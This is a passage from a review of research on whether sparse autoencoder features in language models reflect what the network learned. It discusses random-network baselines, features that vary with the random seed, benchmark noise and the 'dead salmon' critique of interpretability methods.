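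### Features from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied SAEs to networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable weights, and trained separate SAEs on five versions:

- the ordinary trained network
- a network with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
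- the same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input
- the network as it was before training, with its initial random weights
- a control, in which the trained network received fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them and test the descriptions. In the main test, the model saw texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens activated the feature.

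In the largest Pythia model, the score curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored worse than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The randomised networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control in how well the SAE reconstructed their activity. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

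The method may be inventing some features, but the control is evidence that it can't produce convincing features from just anything. If the SAE and labelling model could do that, they would have succeeded on the control too.

The other reading is that the features reflect structure in the text, which survives the random network. Every occurrence of "papers" enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random weights don't erase this regularity. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose the input is x = Fs + noise, where s has only a few non-zero entries and the columns of F are the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

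Wx = (WF)s + W × noise.

The same few features are active, but in new directions, so an SAE may still find them. Like the waves that PCA finds in smooth data, these features are real, but they aren't evidence of what the analyst hoped to find, which here is something the network learned.

A random network may also add structure that its input lacks. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was almost as easy to describe with few features as the output from sparse inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in full-sized models.

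Another of their measures, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate trained from randomised networks. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the randomised networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. An average interpretability score does not reflect this difference because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

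Even then, the description can be wrong. One feature in a randomised network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers considered the results valid but attributed them partly to the automatic labelling. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes avoiding this problem by measuring interpretability without written descriptions.

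### Recovering known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAEs recover the right features from synthetic data. Each data point was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The researchers gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with an overlap above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK has fewer alternative solutions because it allows exactly the same number of active features for every point.

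In a more realistic version of the experiment, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The failure looks less drastic when measured by activity, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity in this experiment, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore capture much of a network's activity and still miss nearly all of its rare features, which may include the one a researcher is looking for.

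### Partly random autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. They kept the trained network, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised it to test what the network learned.

The first of three baselines has fixed random feature directions. In the second, training can adjust the directions, but each must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third has random encoder weights, so chance largely determines which tokens activate each feature, but training can still adjust the directions. The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B.

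| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Directions near a random start | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, such as a text's language or its author's profession. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of a token's feature values with those of another token. A successful edit might make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

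The paper's summary gives scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAE on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. The baseline score for probing comes from random directions and the one for editing from directions near a random start, so neither baseline matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. Across three layers from two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

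Random directions can explain so much of the variance because the SAE selects the few that best fit each token, much as alignment software in cryo-EM selects the best shift for each image. In a simulation with pure noise in 2,304 dimensions and a dictionary of 73,728 random directions, adding up the 160 directions that best match each point, with a suitable scale, explains about 41% of the variance. On real activity, a baseline with evenly spread random directions explained 43%. The 57% in the table comes from random directions with the same covariance as the activity.

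The baseline that stays near its random start can still learn a good deal. A direction that has an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have an overlap of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.02. The baseline can also freely learn which tokens activate each feature, and the interpretability score depends on those tokens. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

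The editing score also has a high floor because it averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. In the tests on a Llama model, one baseline collapsed and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. SAEs with similar editing scores can therefore differ greatly in what they have learned.

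Noise in the benchmarks makes small gaps even harder to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. By that test, a difference between two single-run scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.016 for interpretability or 0.035 for one-feature probing. Scores on two other common measures, which test the effect of removing features, got worse as an SAE's training progressed. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5, but even this separated similar SAEs poorly.

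Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. A high score doesn't establish that an SAE has found the right features. An SAE may still have found some real features when its scores on coarse benchmarks are close to a baseline's.

### Features that depend on the random seed

If an SAE finds features that are really there, a second SAE trained on the same data should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its overlap was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For SAEs with 32,768 features on a Pythia model, 42% were shared. For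 SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

These shares are far above chance. The Pythia model has 768 dimensions, and the nearest of 32,768 random directions in that space would typically have an overlap of only about 0.15. But chance agreement is sometimes harder to rule out. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds with the similarity between random dictionaries. It finds that with limited computing power, an SAE's reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between seeds is still within 1.5% of the random level.

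Many unshared features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but the other SAE had no close counterpart. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. An older SAE design, which penalises total activity instead of fixing the number of active features, was also more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

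The stable features seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words.

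Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region. PCA has a similar ambiguity when data vary equally in every direction within a plane, because any two perpendicular directions in that plane describe the data equally well. As evidence, they report that the unstable features of different SAEs occupied similar subspaces. But these subspaces had an effective size of about 60% of all dimensions, and a subspace that large captures about 60% of a random direction's squared length by chance. This agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the recurrence of individual features.

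More data make the features more reproducible, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million, or about 22,000 tokens per dimension. The reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. Agreement might be lower between SAEs trained from different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the two SAEs started from the same random weights.

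### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, they used a standard analysis of the time and found places in the salmon's brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotional situations. A brain scan contains many thousands of small volumes, and the researchers had tested them without correcting for multiple comparisons.

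The position paper uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- **Estimation error:** The result changes with the data, the random seed or the settings, or the analyst has not corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
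- **Non-identifiability:** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** For example, a researcher shows that a simple classifier can read a concept from the network's activity, then concludes that the network computes that concept.

Correcting for multiple tests would have removed the salmon's apparent responses, but it wouldn't remove the features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks, because those features score far above chance. It would still be a mistake to attribute their scores to learning.

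For such cases the position paper proposes a test against randomised networks. The analyst applies the same method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible P-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes, simple classifiers that read a label from a network's activity. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing at every layer. But they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Words such as "great" and "awful" already reveal much of the answer, and a random network passes that information on. The result doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies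 grew in the later layers.

When probes identified parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers gave better results than the random copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The input embeddings of a trained Pythia model explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers on top of them reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers preserved or slightly improved it. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The difference is statistically clear, but most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

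### Explanations that fit equally well

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the deeper problem is non-identifiability. The paper's simplest example is a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that uses only A, only B, or both predicts every output correctly. More observations can't distinguish these explanations, and preferring the simplest still leaves a tie between A and B.

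Interventions can settle the question. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. A matching intervention on B rules out the explanation that uses only A. In a large network, however, researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

A dictionary of features can have the same problem, because different dictionaries may reconstruct a network's activity equally well. Comparing each with a random network doesn't help choose between them, since both may pass that test. Collecting more tokens may not help either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the data grow, but the proof assumes that there is a single best dictionary and that training finds it. If several dictionaries are equally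 good, each SAE can settle on a different one however much data there is.

The position paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. It argues that even a researcher who believes a network implements one true algorithm, which better methods will find, needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. The problem of multiple explanations seems to be only partial for SAEs, since many of the features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied appeared in nearly every run. A researcher can have more confidence in those features than in one seen only once. But recurrence doesn't establish that the network uses a feature, because SAEs can share the same bias.

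### How researchers use SAEs now

Some of the early enthusiasm for SAEs has faded. Korznikov and colleagues cite a March 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after poor results on practical tasks. SAEs are still widely used, and some applications don't depend on whether the features are the network's own. For example, the position paper cites a 2025 report by Goodfire on using SAE-based probes to detect personal information for the internet company Rakuten. Users can measure such a detector's errors directly by checking its results against known correct answers.

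Practical tasks can also test learned features more fairly than the standard benchmarks do. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding terms, for example between biomedical vocabularies, and gives rare features more weight. For comparison, it replaces the learned encoder with a random one that has the same number of features (131,072) and about the same average number active. On the biomedical tasks, the learned features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random ones, on a scale where 1 means that the correct match always comes first. The random features did worse than the network's original activity. The comparison is slightly uneven, because 11% of the random features were never active in the sample used to set their threshold, but it is good evidence that training the SAE added something useful.

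Random baselines now also appear in applied work. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) catalogues the SAE features of a network that models the course of people's diseases. Its summary statistics exclude the 1,025 of 8,192 features that were active fewer than ten times. It also compares the SAE with random directions, PCA and two other ways of describing the network's activity. Because all these methods describe the same trained network, the comparison can test whether the SAE does better than random directions, but not which features an untrained network would also have produced.
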